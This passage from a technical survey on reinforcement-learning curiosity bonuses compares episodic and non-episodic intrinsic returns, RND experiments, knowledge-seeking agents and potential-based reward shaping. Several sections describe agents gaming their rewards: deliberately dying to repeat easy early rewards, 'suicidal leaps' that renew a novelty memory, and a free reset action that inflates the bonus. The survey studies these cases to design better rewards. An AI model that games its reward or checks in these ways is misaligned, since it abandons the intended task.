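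*Random Expert Distillation* (2019) computes an imitation reward from the same error. It trains the network only on the expert's data, then gives the agent a reward of exp(−σ × error), where σ is a positive constant. With σ = 1 and an error of 0.01, the imitation reward is 0.99, while an RND bonus would be 0.01. The imitation reward stays at 0.99 however often the agent returns to that state, because the network no longer changes. The method adds a separate reward for termination.

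Imitation experiments are therefore a better guide to early training with RND than to later training. They are also a better guide to bonuses that reset each episode, such as the visit count in DoorKey, because these don't fade over training. In both cases a task reward may offset the bonus, whereas an imitating agent usually has no other reward.

The absorbing-state repair is harder to apply to curiosity bonuses, because it relies on demonstrations that show whether the expert's episodes end, and a curious agent has no expert. An RND bonus for the absorbing state wouldn't replace the future bonuses the agent loses by finishing, since that state always looks the same and its bonus would soon fall to nearly zero. It is easier to give the bonus both signs, as with SAC's zero-mean entropy reward, but the imitation results suggest checking whether the bonus is mostly negative early in training.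 If it is, the agent may learn to end its episodes before it has explored much.

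## Letting intrinsic returns continue after the episode ends

A curious agent has no expert demonstrations from which to learn the value of ending an episode, but it can collect more bonuses in the next one. In 2018, Burda and colleagues used the value of that next episode, instead of zero, as the value after an ending, both in their curiosity study and in their paper on RND. The intrinsic return then continues across episodes, and an ending affects it only by moving the agent back to the start.

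### The cost of dying

Episodic and non-episodic returns lead to the same targets on ordinary steps. They differ at the end of an episode:

1. The agent dies and receives a bonus i for that step.
2. The environment resets and returns s₀, the first state of the next episode.
3. An episodic algorithm sets the target for the last step to i. A non-episodic one ignores the done signal and sets it to i + γV(s₀).

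Letting intrinsic returns continue after the episode ends treats the reset as one more transition in a process that never ends. *Deep SPI* (2025), a paper on improving policies safely with a learned model of the environment, notes that an episodic task can be defined this way, with terminal states that lead back to the initial state with probability 1.

If the agent had survived and reached a state s′, the target would have been i + γV(s′). Dying therefore lowers the target by γV(s′) under an episodic return and by γ(V(s′) − V(s₀)) under a non-episodic one. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99, so V(s′) is 10. Under an episodic return, death lowers the target by 9.9. Under a non-episodic return, death leaves the target unchanged if V(s₀) is also 10. If V(s₀) is only 4, perhaps because the agent already knows the early part of the game, death lowers the target by about 5.9.

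| Current path | Start | Cost of death, episodic | Cost of death, non-episodic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.90 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 9.90 | 5.94 |
| 15 | 9 | 14.85 | 5.94 |

The last row adds 0.05 to every bonus in the second row. This raises both values by 5, so the difference between them stays the same. In any process that never ends, adding a constant to every reward raises the return of every policy equally, however often the policy leads to death. Subtracting the mean bonus is therefore harmless here, unlike in an episodic task.

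The constant cancels exactly only if the reset takes no time. *Deep SPI* also gives a definition with a separate reset state, where the agent receives no reward. If the agent spends one step there, it misses one bonus per death. With a bonus of 0.1 per step, each death lowers the return by about 0.1, compared with 9.9 under an episodic return.

The value of the start depends on how quickly the agent can get back to something new. If the agent earns nothing on the way, a start about 91 steps from a frontier worth 10 is worth 4, since 0.99⁹¹ is about 0.4. From 500 steps away, the start is worth only 0.07, and dying loses the agent 9.8, almost as much as under an episodic return. Letting the return continue therefore removes the effect of the bonus's average level, but an agent deep in unfamiliar territory still has a strong reason to stay alive.

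### Curiosity and risk

Burda and colleagues wanted to see what agents do when curiosity is their only motive, so they removed the done signal, which marks the end of an episode and can leak information about the task. Without it, death is "just another transition", which the agent has reason to avoid only if it leads somewhere boring. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and losing the last life restores the full wall. A trained agent has seen the full wall many times, so it can predict it better than a half-broken one. Burda and colleagues think this is why their agent tried to stay alive.

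In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues imagine a player, Alice, who attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. She will probably fail and get a "game over", but success would satisfy her curiosity. If she fails, she loses only the time it takes to replay the familiar part of the game. They argue that an episodic agent in her position would value everything after a failure at zero, which could make it too cautious.

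This can change a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manoeuvre succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the secret room is worth 20 in future bonuses, and staying on the safe path is worth 8. Ignoring discounting within the manoeuvre, an episodic agent values the attempt at 0.3 × 20 = 6 and stays on the safe path. If a new game is worth 4, a non-episodic agent values the attempt at 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8 and tries it. Dying is the worst outcome for both agents, but the non-episodic agent takes the risk because its estimate includes what it can still discover after failing.

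Burda and colleagues make this argument for simulated environments, where the agent loses only its progress when the environment resets. A physical robot that falls may also be damaged or need someone to pick it up. A non-episodic return doesn't account for either unless the designer adds a penalty to the reward.

The argument also applies better to global bonuses than to episodic ones. After many attempts, a global bonus gives little reward for the opening of the game, so an agent gains little by returning there. An episodic bonus makes the opening rewarding again after every reset.

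### Why the task's return still stops

Burda and colleagues point out that if task returns also continued after the episode ended, an agent could exploit this by finding a reward near the beginning of the game, deliberately getting a "game over", and repeating the cycle forever.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point after 10 steps and ends the game 10 steps later. With γ = 0.999 and a return that continues across resets, repeating this cycle is worth about 50. Playing on forever and earning a point every 100 steps is worth about 9.5. Under an episodic return, the first strategy is worth 0.99, because points from later games don't count. Burda and colleagues also clip the game's rewards to between −1 and 1, which can make an easy early reward count as much as a larger one later in the game.

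An agent rewarded only for novelty would have much less incentive to follow the same loop, because the RND bonus for the opening shrinks with repetition, while the game awards the same points each time.

### Two value functions

The agent therefore needs an episodic return for the task and a non-episodic return for novelty. A single value function can't estimate both, because its estimate for the start of the next game would combine future points with future bonuses. When a game ended, the algorithm would have to include both in the return or leave both out.

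RND solves this by estimating the two returns separately. Since a return is a sum of rewards, the total return is also the sum of an extrinsic and an intrinsic part, R = R_E + R_I. One neural network produces two value estimates, or "value heads", V_E and V_I, and their sum is the overall value V. In one-step form, with e for the game's reward, the two targets are:

- extrinsic: y_E = e + γ_E(1 − d)V_E(s′)
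- intrinsic: y_I = i + γ_I V_I(s′)

The done signal d is 1 if the episode ended on that step and 0 otherwise. When an episode ends, s′ is the first state of the next episode. The factor (1 − d) removes that state's value from the extrinsic target, while the intrinsic target keeps it.

RND trains its policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that estimates advantages from several steps at once. The advantage at each step is

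A = δ + γλ(1 − d)A′

where δ is the target minus the current value estimate, A′ is the advantage at the next step, and λ is 0.95. For a fully non-episodic intrinsic return, the factor (1 − d) has to go from this formula as well. Otherwise, an unexpectedly large bonus early in the next episode wouldn't count towards the actions that led to the reset, except through later changes to V_I.

The algorithm calculates separate advantages for the task reward and the bonus, then adds them with default weights of 2 and 1. Suppose the current path is worth 3 in future points, and the novelty values are the same as before, 10 for the current path and 4 from the start. Losing the game then takes away about 6 through the task reward, after doubling, and 5.9 through the bonus. A non-episodic intrinsic return therefore doesn't remove any reason to survive that comes from the task itself.

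Separate estimates also allow separate discount factors. Burda and colleagues settled on 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus, so a task reward 500 steps away keeps about 61 per cent of its value, while a bonus that far away keeps less than 1 per cent. They also expected separate estimates to help because the game's rules for awarding points stay fixed while the bonus changes throughout training.

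### The Montezuma's Revenge experiments

Burda and colleagues tested these choices on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps, collecting keys and opening doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a good player. An episode ended only when the agent lost its last life or reached the limit of 18,000 frames, so the treatment of endings mattered only at those points.

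The first experiment gave agents no task reward and ran each setting five times. Non-episodic agents found more rooms and scored more points than episodic ones. Agents also found more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99. At 0.999, one run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700.

The higher discount factor may do better because the agent has to travel a long way back to unexplored states after it dies, and at 0.999 the next episode contributes much more to the value of dying. But a higher discount factor also makes the agent look further ahead within an episode, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

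Next, Burda and colleagues added the task reward, kept its return episodic and set both discount factors to 0.99. Agents with the non-episodic bonus again reached more rooms than those with the episodic one, but the two groups' average scores were about the same. The difference in rooms was smaller than before, which they suggest was probably because the task reward helped both kinds of agent keep useful behaviour. The difference was smaller still for policies without a memory of earlier observations.

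Using two value functions did not help by itself, since a single one did slightly better when both returns were episodic. Two were useful because they allowed the task reward and the bonus to have different discount factors. Raising the discount factor for the task reward to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising it for the bonus as well made performance worse. This conflicts with the first experiment, in which the higher discount factor had helped exploration, and Burda and colleagues don't resolve the conflict.

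These comparisons support using non-episodic returns for exploration, but they don't show that the agents explored more because they were less cautious. Burda and colleagues measured rooms found and scores, but did not report how often each kind of agent died or how long its episodes lasted. An episodic agent might have found fewer rooms because it avoided risks, or because the bonuses gave it less useful value estimates for some other reason.

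When Burda and colleagues later checked one setting, five runs and ten runs gave very different results. They attribute much of the difference to early choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room, which can determine how an entire run develops. An older version of their code may also have contributed. The size of the gap between episodic and non-episodic agents is therefore uncertain, although its direction was the same with and without the task reward.

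RND's best-known results don't add to this evidence. RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus, and one longer run visited all 24 rooms. Every RND agent in that comparison used a non-episodic intrinsic return, so the gain over PPO combines the effect of the bonus with the effect of letting the intrinsic return continue after the episode ends.

### Returns over a lifetime

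Designers can also count task rewards across episodes without training the agent itself on a return that continues past the end of each episode. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) did this in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* by having a program learn the intrinsic reward. They call an agent's entire training a lifetime, which may contain hundreds of episodes. The lifetime return is the discounted sum of all the task rewards in a lifetime.

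An agent starts each lifetime with a random policy and learns to maximise the intrinsic reward within each episode. An outer program then changes the intrinsic reward function so that agents trained on it collect more task reward over their lifetimes. The outer program uses its own value function to estimate the task reward remaining in the lifetime. RND does the reverse, continuing the intrinsic return across episodes and stopping the task return at the end of each one.

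One of the test environments, Random ABC, has three objects whose rewards are fixed within a lifetime but vary between lifetimes. Object A can give any reward from −1 to 1, and object C any reward from 0 to 0.5. Suppose an agent has found that C gives 0.2 and has not tried A. For a single episode, C is the better choice, because A gives zero on average. But A will turn out better than C 40 per cent of the time, by an average of 0.4, so knowing A's value adds an average of 0.16 to the reward in each later episode. Trying A instead of C loses 0.2 on average, which the agent recovers within two more episodes if rewards are not discounted.

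An episodic objective penalises trying an object and leaves out the benefits in later episodes. Zheng and colleagues compared episodic and lifetime returns as objectives for training the reward function, and found that the lifetime return helped in Random ABC and two related environments. One required a key to open boxes, and in the other the rewards changed during the agent's lifetime. The reward function also needed the history of earlier episodes as input, because without it the reward couldn't depend on which objects the agent had tried.

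The lifetime return doesn't create the same incentive to die repeatedly if a lifetime has a fixed number of episodes, as in these experiments. In Empty Rooms, for example, an agent had 200 episodes to find a hidden goal and keep returning to it. Ending an episode quickly did not give it an extra one, although discounting would slightly favour getting rewards sooner.

The inner agent's intrinsic return is still episodic, so a learned reward that was always positive or always negative could affect how long its episodes last. The outer program's objective favors correcting this effect if it reduces the lifetime return. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the outer program makes this correction, and their results don't show how a hand-designed bonus such as RND would behave under a lifetime objective.

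### Current methods and libraries

Current code follows no single convention. Unity's ML-Agents toolkit, which trains agents in simulated games and other environments, uses the non-episodic approach for curiosity. *Added Reward Providers for Torch (#4280)*, a change to the toolkit's code, introduces an "ignore_done" setting that is off by default but on for the curiosity reward. With the setting on, the program no longer sets the value after an episode ends to zero. According to a comment in the code, this is meant to reduce the "survivor bonus". Each reward also has its own discount factor and value estimate.

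DI-engine, another open-source library, ends intrinsic returns with the episode. According to its *RND* page, its version leaves out non-episodic returns, separate value functions and separate discount factors "for simplicity". Its RND agents get the same kind of bonus as those in the original paper but have a different incentive at the end of an episode.

In its MiniGrid experiments, DI-engine rescales each batch of bonuses to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reward for reaching the goal by up to 1,000. Without the multiplication, the agent did not learn to reach the goal in a small empty room. The documentation attributes this to too much exploration, but an incentive to avoid ending the episode would have the same effect. At γ = 0.99, the discounted bonuses from continuing forever can total up to 100, far more than a goal reward of 1 but less than one of 1,000.

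Rescaling also keeps the bonus from fading as it usually would, because the most novel observation in each batch always receives a bonus close to 1. DI-engine's experiments changed the size of the goal reward but not how episode endings were handled, so they can't show how much of the failure came from the survival incentive.

Recent software for calculating returns usually keeps episodes separate. *rl-triton* (2026), a collection of fast routines for graphics processors, treats terminations and truncations as Pardo and colleagues recommend. It rules out using the next state in memory after a truncation, because that state belongs to another episode. A non-episodic intrinsic return uses that state, so a programmer who wants one has to change the rule for the intrinsic reward alone.

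Malegaonkar and colleagues also use an intrinsic return that stops when the episode ends. For a task in which the agent reproduces a sequence of up to ten tokens, they prove that a non-negative bonus based on what the agent has observed can't change the best policy. Reproducing more tokens increases the task return and never reduces the intrinsic return, so the survival incentive doesn't conflict with the task. The proof depends on this and wouldn't apply to a maze where finishing early is best.

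Some newer work avoids the problem by removing the division into episodes. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) adds the RND bonus to the task reward in a version of SAC for continuing tasks. The value target in this version has no done signal and subtracts an estimate of the average reward. One value function is enough for both rewards because both continue.

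Other papers use separate value functions for other reasons. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) tested ways to combine task rewards with intrinsic rewards in generated mazes. Two value functions worked better than one, both when the maze stayed the same and when it changed between episodes, though in changing mazes the bonuses gave little improvement over the task reward alone. On Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, two value functions brought no benefit when both returns were episodic. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang et al., 2025) uses separate value estimates to detect when a bonus would change which action is best.

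Neither study compares episodic with non-episodic intrinsic returns. RLeXplore examines seven other design questions, including how to normalise observations and rewards, how often to train the novelty networks and whether to combine several bonuses. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that researchers have studied how to treat episode boundaries far less than policy design or reward shaping. No study since 2024 appears to have repeated Burda and colleagues' comparison, so the direct evidence for non-episodic intrinsic returns comes mainly from their 2018 experiments on one game.

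## When dying or restarting is itself rewarding

A non-episodic intrinsic return, which continues across resets, removes the effect of the bonus's average level, but an agent can still gain or lose by dying. Whether it gains or loses depends on the bonus for what it sees as it dies and the bonuses it can collect after the restart. An episodic return includes only the bonus for the fatal step.

| What death brings | Episodic return | Non-episodic return |
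|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar sight | The agent gets one large bonus and gives up all later ones | The agent gets the same bonus and gives up less |
| A familiar start | No effect | Deters a novelty seeker, may attract a surprise minimiser |
| A newly generated level | No effect | May attract a novelty seeker that has used up the current level |
| An empty novelty memory | No effect | May attract a novelty seeker throughout training |

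### The novelty of danger

RND gives a large bonus for observations that are rare in the agent's experience, and dying can produce such observations. Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus through an episode of Montezuma's Revenge in which the agent crossed 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. The bonus spiked four times when the agent lost a life and eight times when it narrowly escaped an enemy. An episode ended only when the agent lost its last life, so after losing an earlier one it kept the bonus and could still earn more.

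An agent gives up more future reward by losing its last life than by losing an earlier one. Suppose an ordinary step earns a bonus of 0.1 and γ is 0.99, so continuing is worth 10. Under an episodic return, the agent gains by dying only if the fatal step earns more than 10, a hundred times the ordinary bonus. Under a non-episodic return, the fatal step must earn more than 6.04 if the starting state has a value of 4, but only more than 0.1 if that value is 10. The bonus for dying should also shrink over time, because each death trains the network on what dying looks like.

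The trained agents often stayed close to danger. Once they had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game. They tentatively suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent has seen them less often than safe ones and still earns a large bonus for visiting them.

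How large that bonus has to be depends on the type of return. In an example where a hazard kills the agent on 1 per cent of steps, a safe place earns 0.1 per step. An episodic agent does better beside the hazard if it earns more than about 0.2 per step there. A non-episodic agent needs only 0.16 if the start is worth 4, and anything above 0.1 if the start is worth 10. Both types of return can therefore lead an agent to stay beside the hazard, but a non-episodic return makes this more likely. Burda and colleagues did not compare the two on this point.

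Some weak evidence suggests that lingering near hazards hurts performance. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) multiplied a bonus for novelty within the episode by an optional factor based on RND. In Pitfall!, a simple version of their agent averaged 15,200 points without the factor and 9,400 with it. They suggest that RND agents' attraction to danger may be one reason, but also point out that many rooms look alike and that the on-screen timer makes every moment look new. Each average comes from only three runs, and the scores varied by thousands of points.

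Agents might stay attracted to danger for longer if they receive a bonus for failing to predict the next observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this kind of bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so they could never predict which side of the boundary they would be on. Similarly, if a repeated action could make a jump fatal, agents would be unable to predict whether they would survive it. RND avoids this particular problem because its network predicts a fixed function of what the agent currently sees.

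### A familiar start

An experienced novelty-seeking agent gets little reward at the start of a game, which is why Burda and colleagues think their curious agent stayed alive in Breakout. An agent that minimises surprise, such as SMiRL, prefers predictable states. With a non-episodic return, a predictable opening could attract it just as a still screen after death could, if it can stay near the opening for long enough. An episodic return doesn't count the opening of the next game.

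The attraction of restarting also depends on whether the agent's record of past states survives the reset. SMiRL normally measures familiarity within the current episode, so death empties the record and the opening states no longer count as familiar, however often the agent has seen them.

### A new level after every death

Many training environments generate a new level for each episode. Suppose each level offers a bonus of 0.1 per step for 100 steps, after which the agent has seen everything and earns nothing. Staying is then worth zero. Dying is also worth zero under an episodic return, so the agent has no preference. Under a non-episodic return, dying is worth 9.9, because the agent can keep collecting bonuses in each new level.

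Reaching the goal would also bring a new level, so the incentive helps with the task if the goal is the easiest way to end the episode, and hurts if the agent can reach a pit sooner. With a global bonus such as RND, the incentive would probably weaken during training as the network learned what the generated levels have in common.

The closest experiment is Random Disco Maze, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built to test exploration without task reward. Each episode starts in a new maze of 21 by 21 squares whose walls change colour at random on every step. Touching a wall ends the episode and generates another maze, so the agent could get a new one almost immediately.

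The agents did not use this shortcut. The Never Give Up agent explored each maze systematically, following a branch to its end before turning back. An RND agent and a version with untrained features explored poorly, but they also learned to avoid the walls. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain that hitting a wall would have limited the agent's intrinsic reward.

That explanation fits an episodic return. The agent learned from stored sequences of steps that never crossed episodes, so its value estimates could not include bonuses from the next maze. The changing colours also gave the two weaker agents constant novelty, so they might have had little to gain from a new maze with either kind of return. No published experiment appears to show an agent dying in order to get a new level, so this incentive remains a prediction from the equations.

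### A novelty memory that empties at every reset

Some methods erase their record of visited places at the start of each episode. Stanton and Clune (2018) did this in *Deep Curiosity Search* because a bonus that carries over between episodes can discourage agents from returning to places that become useful later. For example, an agent may lose interest in a hallway that ends in a locked door before it finds the key. Their method divides the screen into tiles and gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent touches each tile in a game. Never Give Up uses a bonus that shrinks gradually within an episode, to about 1/√n on the nth visit to a similar state.

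An agent could exploit the erasure by restarting. Suppose it can only walk around a loop of ten squares, with a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit to each. It earns 1 per step on the first lap, 0.71 on the second and 0.58 on the third. If it can end the episode after any lap and start again immediately, the values at γ = 0.99 are:

| Plan | Episodic return | Non-episodic return |
|---|---|---|
| Keep walking | 44 | 44 |
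| End the episode after each lap | 9.6 | 100 |

A novelty bonus that resets each episode can reward an agent for restarting, but only if the return continues past the end of the episode. Because this bonus doesn't fade over training, the incentive to restart wouldn't either. Never Give Up doesn't create this incentive, because its training sequences stop at the end of each episode. Deep Curiosity Search uses A2C, a standard algorithm that normally ends the return with the episode as well.

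When Stanton and Clune erased the record of touched tiles after every lost life instead of every completed game, their agents scored no points on Montezuma's Revenge. Videos showed many "suicidal leaps" in which the agent touched new tiles, lost a life and so made the tiles rewarding again. Agents whose record was never erased also scored nothing. Stanton and Clune think this happened because the bonus disappeared too quickly for the agents to learn from it.

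They do not say whether the return continued after a lost life. Suppose a leap takes 20 steps and touches five new tiles, while careful exploration finds one new tile every ten steps. If the return continues, leaping repeatedly is worth about 25 and careful exploration about 10. If the return stops at each lost life, a leap is worth at most 5, but an agent that has not yet learned to explore carefully might still leap. The leaps are therefore the best example of agents dying repeatedly when death renews the bonus, but they don't prove that the renewal attracted the agents.

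Restarting is less rewarding when the agent's memory lasts for several episodes. In another experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues emptied the memory every three episodes and based novelty on the agent's position, room and number of keys. In the second and third episodes, the agent could earn large bonuses only by doing something new. It used a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three episodes, and its average score rose from 14,660 in the first to 34,040 in the third. Under a non-episodic return, however, it would still have a reason to reach the next memory reset quickly.

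An agent may also be able to reset its bonus without ending the episode. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) rewarded agents for reducing internal "needs" through events such as seeing a new view or picking up an object. One version had a free action that set every need to zero and rewarded the agent for the whole reduction at once. In a DoorKey maze, this action cut the average success rate over training from 0.83 to 0.14, below that of an agent with only the task reward. As with erasing a memory, the agent changes its reward by resetting the record used to compute it, but the comparison is loose because Metoyer's action gives its reward immediately, while erasing a memory restores later bonuses.

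### Agents that seek information

Restarting can also reveal information that the agent could not get otherwise. Viteri and colleagues describe an environment with two unknown bits, in which the agent's first action reveals one of them and every later observation is zero, so no policy can learn both. If the agent could restart with the same two bits, it could read the other one, but an episodic return would not reward it for doing so.

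An agent with only one life can't learn anything after a fatal mistake. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposes a relative of AIXI whose only goal is to explore its world completely. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider how this agent would behave if the environment could overwrite its code. They define ρ(h) as the total prior probability of all environments consistent with the agent's history h. The agent tries to maximise −ρ(h) at a fixed number of steps in the future, which means ruling out as many environments as it can by then.

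This quantity is never positive, but it still gives the agent a reason to survive because it counts at the fixed date whether or not the agent's code is intact. Suppose each informative observation halves the remaining probability. An agent that makes ten of them ends at about −0.001, while one that is destroyed after two stays at −0.25 because it learns nothing more. If destruction were worth zero instead, it would be the best outcome.

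Ring and Orseau conclude that the threat of death makes the agent "somewhat more timorous", but it still can't be satisfied by survival alone, because it also has to learn. By contrast, an ordinary reward-maximising agent that can alter its own inputs can give itself the maximum reward at every step, and then it only has to survive. Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but don't formally prove all of them.

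*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the idea to environments that involve chance. Its agent seeks information about how the environment works. The paper shows that the agent doesn't mistake noise for information and avoids traps it could never escape.

Such an agent may still have a reason to test something dangerous eventually. Suppose pressing a button would reveal one bit of information but has a 50 per cent chance of trapping the agent, which could learn ten bits elsewhere. Without discounting, the agent learns an average of six bits if it presses the button first and eleven if it presses it last, so it should learn everything else before pressing it.

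An agent that must eventually behave optimally in every possible environment can't put off exploratory tests forever. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents with this guarantee, called asymptotic optimality. In its strong form, the agent's expected return must approach the best return still available to it, with probability 1, in any environment a computer could simulate. An agent caught in a trap can meet this requirement because no other behavior there would earn a higher return.

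The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. It then has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some behaviour only a limited number of times. There is a possible environment that looks identical so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent has to become optimal there too, so it can't stop trying. It must repeat every behaviour infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring.
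2. Suppose one of those behaviours has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving 100 tries is then at most 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004 per cent. With infinitely many tries, it is zero.

The agent can avoid destruction only if opportunities to destroy itself eventually stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call the lack of such opportunities incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have them. The rewards in the proof lie between 0 and 1, so their sign already gives the agent an incentive to survive. This incentive doesn't protect the agent, because the guarantee requires it to keep testing whether an apparently fatal action might lead to something better.

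Agents that seek information instead of surprise can also end up destroyed or incapacitated. This happens to BayesExp and Inq, two of the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, which choose their exploratory actions for expected information gain. The result does not apply in the same way to a simulated game that restarts after every death, where the agent can try a fatal action repeatedly and lose only time.

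The result does not apply to AIXI because AIXI has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always yields a reward of 0.5, while another yields nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the second action will never yield a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should try that action at the start. If the action still yields nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever yield a reward falls to about 1 per cent, and another try is no longer worth losing 0.5. The agent might miss a better reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when exploration can be fatal.

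A different agent, Mentee, lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. It is more likely to hand over control when the expected information gain is higher. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help. In a simple environment with permanent traps, it outperformed both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its safety depends on the mentor, who has to avoid fatal actions but doesn't need to be an expert at the task.

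## Reshaping a bonus so that it cannot change the best policy

Non-episodic returns and learned absorbing-state rewards both change what an algorithm counts after an episode ends. A designer can instead change the bonus itself so that it adds up to the same total whatever the agent does. The idea comes from reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent towards its task. Careless shaping can distract the agent from that task. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start.

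Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential, Φ, assigns a number to each state, for example a higher number to states nearer the goal. The agent gains reward by moving to a state with higher potential and loses it by moving back, so without discounting, the bonuses add up to zero whenever the agent returns to where it started. They also proved that no other kind of addition to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

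### The term left over at the end

The discounted sum of these rewards over three steps is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

When the discounted bonuses are summed over T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence the starting potential, Φ(s₀). If the process never ends and the potentials are bounded, the final term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, that term remains, and the agent's actions can affect both T and the final state. The bonus is therefore guaranteed not to change the best policy only if γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero or doesn't depend on what the agent does.

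Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings. One has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has a task reward of zero and a potential of 1,000. The agent starts from a state with a potential of zero. At γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are:

| Ending | Task reward | With the original potentials | With both final potentials set to zero |
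|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 | 100 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 + 990 = 990 | 0 |

With the original potentials, the agent prefers the wrong ending for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.10. Setting both final potentials to zero makes it prefer the right one.

Ng and colleagues required only that there be no shaping reward after the goal, which isn't enough because the shaping reward for the step into the goal already includes the goal's potential. Grześ had earlier proposed removing the shaping reward from the last step, but this only moves the problem back to the state before that step. He also shows that in a game with two agents, a large potential on a bad ending can give both agents a reason to go there.

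The leftover term can also give the agent an incentive to survive. Suppose Φ is −10 in every state, including the last, and γ is 0.99. Each step then earns −9.9 + 10 = 0.1, the constant bonus from earlier examples, and the discounted total is 10(1 − 0.99ᵀ), which grows with the length of the episode. If the final potential is zero instead, the last step earns 10 and the discounted total is always 10. The agent loses no bonus by finishing, because the 10 it receives on the last step equals the value of receiving 0.1 per step forever.

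Giving all endings the same non-zero potential leaves the best policy unchanged when there is no discounting, as Grześ notes. This example also shows why that isn't enough with discounting, since an agent can still change γᵀ by finishing sooner or later.

Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a training episode stops, including at a time limit. This is correct if the algorithm also values everything after the limit at zero. If the algorithm instead bootstraps from the state at the limit, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, the designer should keep that state's ordinary potential, Φ. Shaping already lowers the state's estimated value by Φ, which cancels the potential in the bonus, so setting the potential to zero would introduce an error of −γΦ. Grześ doesn't discuss this case, but the result follows from the equations.

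### Taking the bonus back

A novelty bonus depends on the agent's history, so a designer usually can't write down a potential for it in advance. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that the designer doesn't need to. If U_t is the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode, then the bonus at step t is U_t − γU_{t+1}. This is already a difference of potentials, with Φ = −U. The program can give the bonus without calculating U, and only the bonus at the last step needs to change.

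Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus F as usual until the last step. In an episode of N steps, numbered from 0, the last step then earns

F′_{N−1} = −(γ^{−(N−1)}F₀ + γ^{−(N−2)}F₁ + … + γ^{−1}F_{N−2})

Suppose an agent earns bonuses of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 before a fourth and final step. At γ = 0.99, it receives about −1.88 on the last step. Discounted to the start of the episode, that is about −1.82, which exactly cancels the discounted sum of the three bonuses.

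Delaying the end of the episode doesn't help the agent, because the correction for each past bonus grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, which exactly offsets discounting. Any new bonus is also offset by its own correction. The remaining intrinsic return at every point in the episode therefore depends only on bonuses the agent has already received.

PBIM requires episodes to end, but they can be any length, and the length need not be known in advance. The bonus also can't depend on actions the agent takes later. RND and prediction error meet this second condition, but empowerment doesn't, nor does the version of C-TeC that sums distances to later states in the same episode.

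Forbes and colleagues saw a practical problem with this version. If the bonuses are positive, the last step has a large negative reward, so an agent may at first learn that states near the end are bad and states near the start are good, which is usually the opposite of what exploration needs. They therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts a running mean from each bonus before computing the correction. Unlike SAC's zero-mean entropy reward, the subtraction can't create an incentive to end the episode, because the last step cancels the subtracted amounts too.

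The table compares the methods in DoorKey with a visit bonus of α/n. It shows the average episode length at the end of training, out of a maximum of 640 steps.

| Method | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| Normalised PBIM | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

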